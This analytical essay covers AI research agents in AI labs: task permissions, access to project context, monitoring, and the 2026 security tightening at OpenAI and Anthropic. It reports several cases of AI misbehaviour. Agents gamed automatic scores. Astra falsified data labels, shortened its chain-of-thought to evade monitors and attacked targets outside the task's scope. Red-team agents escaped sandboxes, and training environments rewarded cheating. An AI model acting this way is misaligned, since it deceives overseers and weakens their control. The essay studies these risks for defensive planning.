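The two agents did not try to cheat in any significant way, and they dropped their attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Several of the agents with an automatic score, however, exploited it. An automatic test makes a task easier to separate, but the agent can also game the test.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding agent, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models. They say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If it depends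 mostly on improving scores, a company could get most of the value from narrow tasks.

### How often people have to step in

OpenAI's figures suggest a similar division of labour inside a company. Agents handle well-defined tasks and do very little high-level planning, while people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale an idea up. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

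That last figure may understate how much help agents need across all research. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended tasks probably end that way more often than well-defined ones. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it excludes those that failed even though a person tried to help.

It would be useful to know what people did when they intervened. They might have corrected a mistake, supplied a fact missing from the task description, changed the goal or granted access to another file. Better permissions could remove the need for most interventions if people were mainly granting access, but if they were mainly correcting the agent's judgement, wider permissions would not help and might let its mistakes do more damage.

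Interventions matter more when each person supervises several agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, and more and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Dividing projects and joining the results could well be among those tasks.

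Success rates generally rose between January and July, for both short and long tasks. People can therefore hand over larger tasks, so a project would have to be split into fewer pieces. But a larger task usually needs more files and more kinds of experiment, so it will probably need wider permissions.

### Setting permissions from a task description

A company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day can't ask a security engineer to choose the permissions for each one. It could give every agent in a team the same permissions, but then each would have many permissions it didn't need. Software could instead read the task description and grant only the permissions the task seems to require.

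Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 artificial office tasks from an invented company with six departments. The dataset listed the minimum permissions each task needed, out of 15 possible ones such as reading a database or sending an email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict this list from the task's description, and tested it on the other 100.

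He weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. Limits based on the department removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. Adding the task classifier raised the average reduction to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

| Method | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
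| Task classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both together | 84.4% | 23% |

The exposure figures count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so readers need the last column to interpret them. A system that denied every permission would remove 100% of the exposure but make every task impossible.

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should be denied a permission they needed, and precision should be at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions granted were necessary. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples and no special training, wrongly restricted only 11% of tasks, but its precision was 0.84. The trained classifier's mistaken refusals were spread fairly evenly over twelve permissions, so no single rule would fix most of them.

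Even the 10% standard may be too lenient for research, where one task often depends on another. If each task has a 21% chance of losing a necessary permission, and the errors are independent, only about 9% of ten-task projects would finish without losing one. At 10% per task, about 35% would. In the remaining projects, someone would have to grant the missing permission or the agent would have to find a way to work without it.

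All the tasks in the test were legitimate. An attacker who could alter a task description might get the classifier to grant too many permissions. The classifier would also need testing on tasks from a department absent from its training data, because it may have partly learned what each department usually needs.

### Why research should be harder to predict

An office task usually contains strong clues about the permissions it requires. A request to email a report to the auditors, for example, implies that the agent needs the report and an email account. But a research task is often a question, and the permissions the agent needs depend on what it finds.

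The personas project shows how much those needs can change. After an early test failed, the agent repeated its negative result on several sizes of one family of models and then on a second family. An AI reviewer rejected the draft and asked for stronger experiments. The agent later compared its method with a rival one on three accelerators, which overturned the paper's main claim. A permission list based on the original question might well have left out the rival method or the extra accelerators, and the agent would then have submitted the paper without learning that its main claim was wrong.

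Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, argue that the authority an agent needs can change while it works, as new subgoals appear. In their example, an agent that summarises the open issues in one code repository needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token would give it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. A narrow token would be much safer, but the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

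How finely permissions are divided also matters. Noyan found that his permission to read databases covered both harmless and sensitive data, and he recommends splitting it by sensitivity. A research cluster might have separate permissions for thousands of datasets, checkpoints and code folders. Narrower permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they also give the classifier many more chances to leave out something the agent needs.

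The tasks with the most predictable permissions are usually the separable ones. AlphaEvolve can work for thousands of rounds with the same permissions because the user has fixed the inputs, the editable code and the test. To set the right permissions for an open question, someone would have to predict the course of the research, and anyone who could do that might not need the research.

### Fixed grants and grants on request

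A company can set an agent's permissions before work starts or let the agent request more as it goes. Fixed permissions are easy to inspect and need no one to answer requests, but one missing permission can stop the work. Granting permissions on request suits research better because the agent can ask once it knows what it needs. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) favour deciding on each action separately over granting broad trust at the start.

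Somebody has to decide on each permission request, which is difficult to do carefully when there are many. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. That doesn't prove they approved too much, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But their attention faded as the prompts added up, a problem the company calls approval fatigue. If a dangerous request comes after 50 routine ones, the user may approve it out of habit.

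A sandbox can remove many of the prompts. Anthropic added one that let Claude Code read files and write inside its own workspace without asking, while blocking the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. People can give more thought to the remaining requests, which are more likely to matter because they involve something outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Work on a kernel might need this setup only once, but a research agent that keeps needing new datasets and tools would require its user to reconfigure the sandbox repeatedly.

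Experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it is working. This may be a better use of their attention, since a series of harmless-looking steps can still lead in the wrong direction. Interrupting only works if someone is watching and can tell that the agent has gone off course, which is hard with several agents or an experiment that runs overnight.

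#### Permissions with a price

Parkinson and colleagues suggest a compromise between the two approaches. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can get others automatically, within limits its owner sets in advance. It holds each extra permission for a limited time and pays for it from a budget that gradually refills. The agent can see the cost of each option before choosing and return permissions early to save money.

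The price depends partly on what a permission allows. Reading might cost 1 unit, writing 3 and changing settings 9. It also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. If the agent already has a fraction φ of the combination, the multiplier is

1 / (1 − φ).

One rule in the proposal forbids an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change things. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and 3 for an agent with two, and the system always refuses to grant the third.

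A visible price could help because agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary access over 30% of the time. But nobody has tested whether prices would change this, and an agent may not try to save its budget unless its instructions or training give it a reason to.

The rule against combinations would be awkward for research. The agent that tested the new optimiser read papers from the web, which are untrusted, and the company's training code, which is sensitive. It also submitted jobs and saved code, so it had all three parts of the forbidden combination. Under the proposal, a session cannot satisfy the rule by giving up a permission, because the agent may remember what it read. The company would have to divide the work between separate agents, with one reading the papers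 and another writing the code, for example. But the proposal cannot track information passed between unrelated agents, so dividing the work could hide the combination without removing it.

### When narrow permissions combine

Dividing research into narrow tasks creates more agents, and they use each other's work more often. Ten agents can directly influence one another in 90 ways, and 100 agents can do so in 9,900. Someone who reviews each agent's permissions separately could easily miss the effects of these links.

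Suppose one agent tests changes to the optimiser and writes the results to a shared folder. It can start a large training run only after a second agent reads those results and approves the run. The second agent cannot start a run itself. Even with authority split this way, the first agent can obtain approval by writing a misleading result, perhaps by mistake or because someone planted an instruction in a file it read.

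Parisel calls this decision manipulation. He also looks for the reverse, where the agent with the power to approve can steer the agent that uses the approval. Another pattern is an agent that can influence two parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate. Influence can also pass through several agents, so if A can influence B and B can influence C, A's reach includes everything C can do.

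To decide which links matter, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is between 1 and 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering share only a division at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between a sensitive finance resource and a sensitive engineering one is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources inside one small finance group, at depth 3, are 1.75/128 apart, or about 0.014. Parisel sets the threshold at 0.22, so the map shows links between finance and engineering but not those within the small group.

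This could suit a research laboratory poorly. The agent that tests the optimiser and the one that approves its training run might belong to the same small team, so the map would leave out the link between them. The laboratory could lower the threshold, but the map might then contain so many links that reviewers would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

Another option is to ban risky combinations of permissions, but Noyan's results show that this can block many legitimate tasks. His system banned certain pairs, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. The bans had no effect when the task classifier was working, because it never granted a banned pair. When he removed the classifier and left only the department limits, the bans blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Only one of the 57 would have used both permissions in a banned pair.

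Noyan suggests checking what an agent actually uses and removing its web access only after it has read an uploaded file. He has not tested this, and it would not catch two agents if one reads the file and the other uses the web. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated permissions among the main unsolved problems in agent security.

The company can break some of the links by changing how agents hand over their work. In the optimiser example, a separate program could do the scoring, so the agent seeking approval would no longer write the evidence for it. AlphaEvolve has the same protection because it cannot modify its evaluation function. But many research results are explanations or recommendations that no program can score. For those, a person would have to check the evidence before the second agent acts on it.

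## What is lost when an agent cannot see the whole project?

A researcher who asks an agent to test a new optimiser knows more than she writes in the task description. She may know that a colleague tried something similar in March, or that part of the cluster has been unreliable all week. This is project context, the knowledge of goals, past results, internal code and conventions that bears on a task but is not in its description. An agent with wide access can look for this context, but a sandboxed agent has only what somebody thought to put in the sandbox.

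Four kinds of context matter for most research: the goal behind a task, earlier failed attempts, internal code and its conventions, and live logs from large runs.

### The goal behind a task

Suppose a company's model is slow to answer customers. An engineer traces much of the delay to one kernel and asks an agent to speed it up on large batches of requests, because those are easy to time. The agent makes the kernel 30% faster on large batches and slightly slower on small ones. Most customer requests arrive in small batches, so customers now wait longer. The agent did what the engineer asked, but if it had known the purpose was to answer customers faster, it could have timed small batches too.

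Giving an agent a score without a purpose can have the same effect. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI says that models working harder on a post-training test sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation. OpenAI calls this a poor research decision, and it lowered the models' performance. Telling them what the trained model was for might have helped, but OpenAI doesn't report trying this.

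A story from the wartime atomic bomb project suggests how much knowing the goal of their work can matter to people. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls taking over a group that used punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had recruited bright young technicians but told them nothing about the numbers they were punching, and the group had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work, and the group then solved nine problems in three months.

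The technicians also began to invent better methods. Each problem was a deck of cards that went through the machines repeatedly, and an error used to mean going back and repeating the work. The group noticed that an error affected only the neighbouring cards at first and spread a little further with each cycle. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error, which moved faster than the full deck of 50, and used it to correct the full deck. Someone who knew only which holes to punch would have had little reason to think this was safe.

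This is one participant's recollection, and the numbers are imprecise. Nine problems in three months is nine times the old rate, but Feynman also recalls a colleague putting the output at nearly two problems a month, which is about six times. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a fall from three months per calculation to less than three weeks, a little over four times faster. Other things had also changed. The previous leader had become absorbed in playing with the machines and had stopped supervising, and the group had started to run two or three problems at once on cards of different colours. Some of the gain also came from morale, since the technicians were excited to learn that they were helping to fight a war and worked through the night, which an AI agent does anyway.

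A little evidence about models comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on a simulated study of the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt included an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified none, though the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. Knowing why the labels mattered seems to have made Astra less likely to falsify them. But Astra often mentioned in these tests that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo cautions against reading much into its low rates of misbehaviour. We also can't tell from the result whether the explanation made the research any better.

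### Earlier failed attempts

The optimiser agent used 576 accelerator-hours to find its 9% saving. Suppose another team had already tested nearly the same optimiser, seen a similar saving, and dropped the idea because it needed too much memory on large models. The agent can't read that team's notes, and it doesn't run into the memory problem itself because its own models are small. It repeats the experiment, and a reviewer spends a day on the result before somebody remembers the first attempt, which a search of the old notes would have turned up in minutes.

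When many agents work in isolation, they repeat much of each other's work. If 50 agents each test 10 ideas chosen at random from the same list of 200, they run 500 tests and still miss about 15 ideas. With a shared record of results, they could cover the whole list in 200 tests. Some of the 300 extra tests would be useful as checks on the others, but repeating tests at random is a poor use of compute.

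Published papers are a poor substitute for a company's own notes, because researchers seldom publish what didn't work. The notes may be the only record that an idea failed, but they are also among the documents the company would least like to leak.

A record of failures can mislead too. An idea may have failed because of a bug, or because the models were too small for it to help. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising ideas after a few quick trials. If those agents had written "tried, does not work" in a shared record, others might have dropped the ideas without any trial. A useful entry would give the model size, the settings and the reason for stopping, so a later reader can judge whether the failure still applies.

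### Internal code and its conventions

Suppose a company's training code schedules learning rate changes by tokens processed, while an agent assumes it uses the more familiar count of training steps. In the agent's small runs, every step processes the same number of tokens, so the two counts rise together and nothing goes wrong. But the company's main run increases the number of tokens per step halfway through, and from then on the learning rate changes at the wrong times. Everyone on the team knows the convention, so nobody thought to include it in the task, and the agent had no way to notice the fault.

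Agents that can read the code seem to handle changes specified by a person fairly well. In Monorepo-Bench, an internal test that OpenAI describes in its GPT-5.5 system card, an agent gets a large company repository from before a past change and a written description of that change. Hidden tests check the agent's version. By July 2026, scores were close enough to the ceiling that OpenAI replaced the test. But an agent can pass without following conventions that the hidden tests don't check.

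Experienced programmers also know many things about a project that are not in its files. This may partly explain a surprising 2025 result from METR, which found that open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR randomly allowed or forbade the tools for each task. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience.

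The tools worked mainly through a code editor, so they could presumably read the code. But they lacked the developers' memory of five years of decisions, such as which tidy-looking solution the maintainers had already rejected. The developers could have supplied that knowledge, but explaining it takes time, as does correcting work done without it. The tools of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's, and the overall result doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

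That trial is now dated, and METR (2026) reports on a second one, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both include no effect. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks for that reason, and others declined to take part. METR considers the data very weak evidence about how much the benefit has grown.

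The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, which should contain less unwritten knowledge. If missing context were the main obstacle, AI should have helped these developers more than the returning ones. The estimates suggest it helped them less, but this is very weak evidence against the idea because the intervals overlap heavily and the groups differ in many other ways.

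### Live logs and faults in large runs

Suppose a team trains a large model on a new dataset and the final loss is disappointing. The team gives an agent only the dataset and the final loss, and asks what went wrong. The agent finds some low-quality text and blames that. In the training log, which the agent can't see, the loss jumps on the second day, just after a machine failed and the run restarted from a damaged checkpoint. The team throws away a good dataset and doesn't fix the fault in its checkpoints.

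Finding this sort of fault may be one of the most valuable things agents now do inside AI companies. Staff at OpenAI report that coding agents excel at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main help channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they aren't asking people for help in another channel instead.

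An agent can find out why a job failed only if it can see internal systems. A model learns a lot in training about common errors in public software but nothing about last night's change to a private storage service. The agent may need the job's settings, the recent code changes and the logs of other jobs that failed at the same time. With only the error message, it can offer the generic advice that a researcher could find on the web.

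OpenAI calls the reports anecdotal, and the fall in requests is only a correlation. Researchers may ask for less help because the infrastructure or documentation has improved. The team that gave up its office hours may have prevented some later questions by fixing the systems behind them. The fall in requests also doesn't show that the agents' answers were right, since a researcher who follows bad advice doesn't ask for help until she discovers the mistake.

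OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests the skill more directly, with 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Some affected large training runs or launches. The problems include unexplained drops in performance, strange training measurements and subtle bugs. The model gets a container with the code and the records of the relevant runs, and has one attempt to explain the cause. The GPT-5.5 system card has the latest scores, for three models. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%, or about one problem in 20.

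The low scores are weaker evidence than they seem that access to context isn't enough. OpenAI dropped the test when it released GPT-5.6, having found that some of the problems were not solvable under the test conditions. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps the container lacked information that the original team had, such as a log from another system or the memory of whoever made the change. In that case the low scores would partly reflect missing context rather than the models' skill.

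Scores are much higher on a related test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, and OpenAI reports 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to 32 of the 41. Astra was still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability, which the company equates with a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would have taken a person longer to fix.

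OpenAI notes that many of these bugs require a search through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. An agent without access to that information would probably solve few of them, however capable it was. OpenAI doesn't report how scores change when some of this information is missing, which a company would need to know to decide how much its agents should see.

### Wide reading with narrow action

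An agent can get all four kinds of context just by reading. In the damaged checkpoint example, the agent needs to read the run's log and the record of machine failures. It can then recommend that the team repeat part of the run, and a person can decide whether to do so. A company could use the same read-only controls that protect production code to let agents read widely while tightly limiting what they can change, run or contact.

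Some faults, like the one behind Anthropic's crashing training jobs, are hard to find without changing anything. A read-only agent could have narrowed down the possible causes, then tested each on a small copy of a failing job within its own compute quota. This would work if the copy crashed too. A fault that appears only when thousands of machines run together would still need somebody with access to the cluster.

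Letting an agent read widely has its own dangers, as Los Alamos also shows. Klaus Fuchs, a spy who worked there, carried the laboratory's secrets to Santa Fe by car. He could do the damage with what he knew, without the authority to order or alter anything. An agent that can read all of a company's research notes and training code could likewise cause a very serious leak without any write permission, if it found a route out of the sandbox.

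Limiting what an agent can read also makes misuse harder. An agent trying to get around a control, perhaps because someone planted an instruction in a file, first has to know how the control works. Internal documents may describe what the monitoring software checks for or where the hidden tests are. OpenAI found in one evaluation that telling Astra about a monitor on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, could make Astra shorten that reasoning disproportionately. This occasionally let it evade monitors that were given only the reasoning. An agent with access to all the company's files might learn of the monitor without anyone telling it.

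A company could therefore let agents read most things but exclude passwords, hidden tests, the monitoring code and the main model's weights. This list of exclusions is much shorter than a list of everything an agent might need, but mistakes in it are more dangerous. Nothing appears to go wrong when somebody forgets to exclude a secret, whereas an agent with narrow access gets stuck and asks for a file that somebody forgot to include.

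The company can also record what each agent reads. An agent that opens 3,000 files about unreleased products while investigating a checkpoint deserves a closer look. The record is less useful for open-ended research, where it is harder to tell which files are irrelevant.

### Summaries written by people

A more cautious option is for a researcher to read the project's records and write a page or two covering what the agent needs to know. The agent sees only those pages, and the researcher can leave out anything secret.

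The military wanted something like this at Oak Ridge, where a plant was processing uranium for the bomb. The officer in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff how to store the material safely without explaining the physics. Feynman objected that people couldn't follow rules unless they understood the physics behind them. The officer agreed after five minutes' thought, and the staff then made their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

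Summaries for agents should probably give reasons too. An agent told only "Keep batches below 512" has to obey the rule everywhere or guess when to break it. If the summary adds that larger batches overload the network between servers, an agent whose experiment runs on one server can work out that the limit doesn't apply.

The author should also spell out what is off limits, even if it seems obvious. The Astra system card reports simulated security tests by UK AISI in which Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs. The task description in those runs didn't mention internet access. When UK AISI changed the description to rule it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

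Writing these summaries takes researchers' time. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, a researcher directs about 25 hours of agent work a day. If a typical task takes an agent four hours, each researcher assigns about six tasks a day. At 20 minutes per summary, she would spend two hours a day writing them.

A summary of the whole project would take less time. If it took three hours to write and an hour a week to update, the total over four weeks would be seven hours, or three and a half minutes for each of about 120 tasks. It would cover the goal, the main conventions and the best-known failures, but leave out much of what matters to any one task.

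Short instructions can be enough when the agent can look up the rest. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". An OpenAI researcher said this work might previously have been done by a team of senior researchers. The prompt covered training configurations, the choice of accelerators and launch scripts, so Sol could presumably read the company's files. Its success is therefore better evidence for giving agents broad read access than for giving them short summaries.

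Written context can replace access more fully when the task is predictable. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents write fast kernels for the company's own hardware and are given reference materials and a way to run and check their code. Astra performs strongly on this test. OpenAI has to prepare the materials only once, and every agent working on the same hardware can use them.

Diagnosing a failed run is the hardest case, because the researcher who summarises it doesn't know the cause and so can't tell which details matter. She might reasonably leave out a routine restart on the second day, even though it involved the damaged checkpoint that caused the failure. A summary of a run still in progress may also be out of date within hours. Another agent could write and constantly update the summaries, with a person checking them for secrets, but that agent would need the wide access that the company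 was trying to avoid giving.

OpenAI's 41 bugs would be a good way to test how much summaries lose. Agents could try each bug twice, in separate sessions, once with the full code and records and once with a one-page summary. Whoever writes the summary must not know the bug's cause, or their choice of what to include will give it away. The test should also record how long each summary took to write, since an hour spent on one is worthwhile for a bug that would take a researcher two days, but not for one that would take an hour and a half.

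## What happened when laboratories tightened their agents' access?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened access inside their research environments after their models got into outside systems. These changes are some of the best public evidence of how much restrictions hinder work at a leading AI company, because they affected real projects and OpenAI published some figures on the disruption. However, nobody planned them as an experiment, and there was no control group.

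Most of those figures concern models in training, which run their own code as they attempt problems, rather than the coding agents that help researchers. Both need sandboxes, network controls and limited permissions, so many of the practical problems are probably the same. But the figures are better evidence of the burden of moving research into a stricter environment than of what a research agent can achieve there.

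### OpenAI's shutdown in July and the limits on Astra

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service that its training runs used. Many reinforcement-learning runs could not continue because the models had nowhere to run their code. OpenAI restored a more limited service fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It later reported that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed their workflows, but gave no percentage.

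A second restriction followed on August 7, when early tests suggested that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI required Astra to run in higher-security environments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements. Over the following week, the accelerator allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

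These three percentages determine how much compute the two groups had relative to each other. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 units before August 7. They lost 59.2 units, and the other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3 units. Since this was a 17.2% increase, the other models started with about 293 units, or 2.9 times the Astra-class allocation.

| Models | Before August 7 | A week later | Change |
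|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | About −2% |

Astra's share of this compute fell from about 25% to 11%, but the total hardly changed. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers switching to other models, which also fits what some of them reported.

The 2% fall leaves out the damage done in July, because the comparison starts after the container shutdown had disrupted reinforcement learning. Astra's workload was also unusual between July 20 and August 6, when most of its compute went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. Some of the other models' gain may have been a recovery from July, as OpenAI allowed more workloads to resume, and might have happened without the new limits on Astra.

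### Why busy accelerators can hide a loss

Accelerators are expensive, and researchers usually have more experiments than they can run. If one team can't use its share, another will. Total use can therefore stay steady even if the new experiments are much less valuable than the ones they replaced.

If an hour of accelerator time on another model is worth half as much to the company as an hour on Astra, the total value of the research would fall by about 14% with the allocations in the table, although total hours fell by only 2%. If it is worth a quarter as much, the value would fall by about 27%. The loss could be larger if researchers had already run their best experiments on the other models and used the extra time for weaker ideas.

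How much a team loses depends on what it is studying. A team comparing two optimisers could probably switch from Astra to an older model without much trouble, but one trying to find out whether Astra conceals its mistakes has to use Astra.

Allocation figures also don't measure how much work the accelerators did. In a stricter sandbox, a job might wait longer for data, or crash more often because a service it relied on is gone, and still count as the same number of accelerators. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", which the 2% fall alone would not have suggested.

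Many of the paused experiments could run later, so their value was not necessarily lost. A two-week delay may matter very little if nobody is waiting for the result, but it can hold up ten researchers who need that result to choose their next experiments.

OpenAI could choose which projects would wait longest, and it moved safety and alignment workloads to the secure environments first. In November, it reported that documented workweeks on safety and alignment had risen 77% from January to September, with much faster growth after its response to the July incident. The increase came partly from new staff and partly from researchers who moved from other subjects. Measures of accelerator use can't account for any discoveries those researchers would have made had they not moved.

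### Anthropic's reassigned staff and paused training

Anthropic started earlier, in early April, when its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. This took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from reinforcement learning or from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

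If each of the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this, the total would be 1,500 weeks, or about 30 years of one person's work. Anthropic doesn't report how long they spent. Because these were product engineers, much of the time directly lost would probably have gone to its products. The number of researchers who changed jobs would be more useful for estimating the effect on research, but Anthropic doesn't report that either.

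Anthropic also froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, starting in April. These environments are the tasks, tools and scoring that a model practises on in reinforcement learning. The company was creating them faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. Others were misconfigured in ways that risked teaching a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

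The main purpose of that month's freeze was to improve the quality of training, so it shouldn't be counted as time lost to access restrictions. The freeze may even have saved compute later, since training on a broken task is wasteful and can make a model worse.

The pause after the July incidents had more to do with containment. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using higher-risk environments to train unreleased models while it built a classifier to monitor them. It also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of these models and, more briefly, its own evaluations. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

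The manual reviews show how a security rule can delay research even when there are plenty of accelerators. If 60 environments need a review and two people can each check three a day, the last environment will be ready after ten working days, however much compute the company has. Anthropic publishes nothing comparable to OpenAI's allocation figures, so we can't tell whether its researchers found other uses for the compute in the meantime.

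### Restrictions and deliberate pauses

OpenAI restricted its agents' access and paused some training at about the same time, which makes its data hard to interpret. The fall in compute after July 20 includes the effect of a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

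In mid-August, the company was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It wanted to test its safeguards and use smaller runs to gather more evidence that the model behaved as intended. The large run might therefore have been delayed even if a secure environment had been ready.

A company that had built strict environments from the start would have avoided much of this disruption. The fall in compute therefore probably overstates how much permanent restrictions would hinder research. It also doesn't help us estimate that effect, because a paused experiment provides no data on how well it would have run under the new rules.

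OpenAI could estimate how much the restrictions hindered research by using its own records to compare similar experiments before July 20 and after their move to a secure environment, leaving out the weeks in between. It would need measures such as how many experiments each researcher finished, how often jobs failed and how much compute each useful result took. Teams were also getting better agents and more compute during 2026, so a simple comparison could miss any harm the restrictions did.

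The pause in September was shorter. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on October 1. The company has kept a strict ban on live internet access during frontier training.

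### One-off costs and lasting costs

Suppose a team finishes 20 experiments a week, loses three weeks moving to a secure environment, and then finishes 18 a week under the new limits. The team loses 60 experiments to the move and two more each week to the limits, so after 30 weeks under the limits the two losses are equal. A company that looked only at the first month would miss that the weekly loss eventually becomes the larger one.

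The main measures at the two companies can be sorted in the same way.

| Measure | Type | How long the cost lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Moving workloads to secure environments | Restriction | Mostly until the move is complete |
| Reassigning Anthropic's engineers | Work to build restrictions | Until the teams return |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Pause | Two weeks in summer, 11 days in autumn, plus any knock-on delays |
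| Monitoring models as they work | Restriction | As long as the monitoring continues |
| Testing the defences | Upkeep of restrictions | As long as the company relies on them |
| Training without live internet access | Restriction | Until OpenAI trusts its other safeguards more |

#### Monitoring

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a workload adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the model, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, then pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute.

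If a training run spends half its compute on inference, a 20% overhead on that inference adds 10% to the total. A fixed budget would then cover about 9% less training. For a workload that consists entirely of monitored inference, it would cover about 17% less.

False alarms cause disruption that is harder to plan for. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unusual but harmless command might therefore halt an experiment overnight if nobody can explain it in time.

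These burdens look small beside the value that OpenAI's researchers place on their agents. In a survey, the company asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If agents used a tenth of a team's compute, monitoring all of their work would take about 2% of the team's compute. But the survey question was hypothetical, and it compared having agents with having none. It would be more useful to know what researchers would give up to remove the restrictions from agents they already have.

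#### Testing and the offline web

OpenAI also uses teams of its own models to attack its research environments and find weaknesses. These agents found ways out, and the company strengthened its defences before training resumed in October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the computing power used for this testing as vast. According to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has reserved substantial compute to continue the tests. It hasn't published an amount, so the tests could use more or less compute than monitoring does.

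Models in training now use a large stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. If so, the models may lose little from the block. However, a stored copy has to be updated and can't fully reproduce a live service that changes as people use it.

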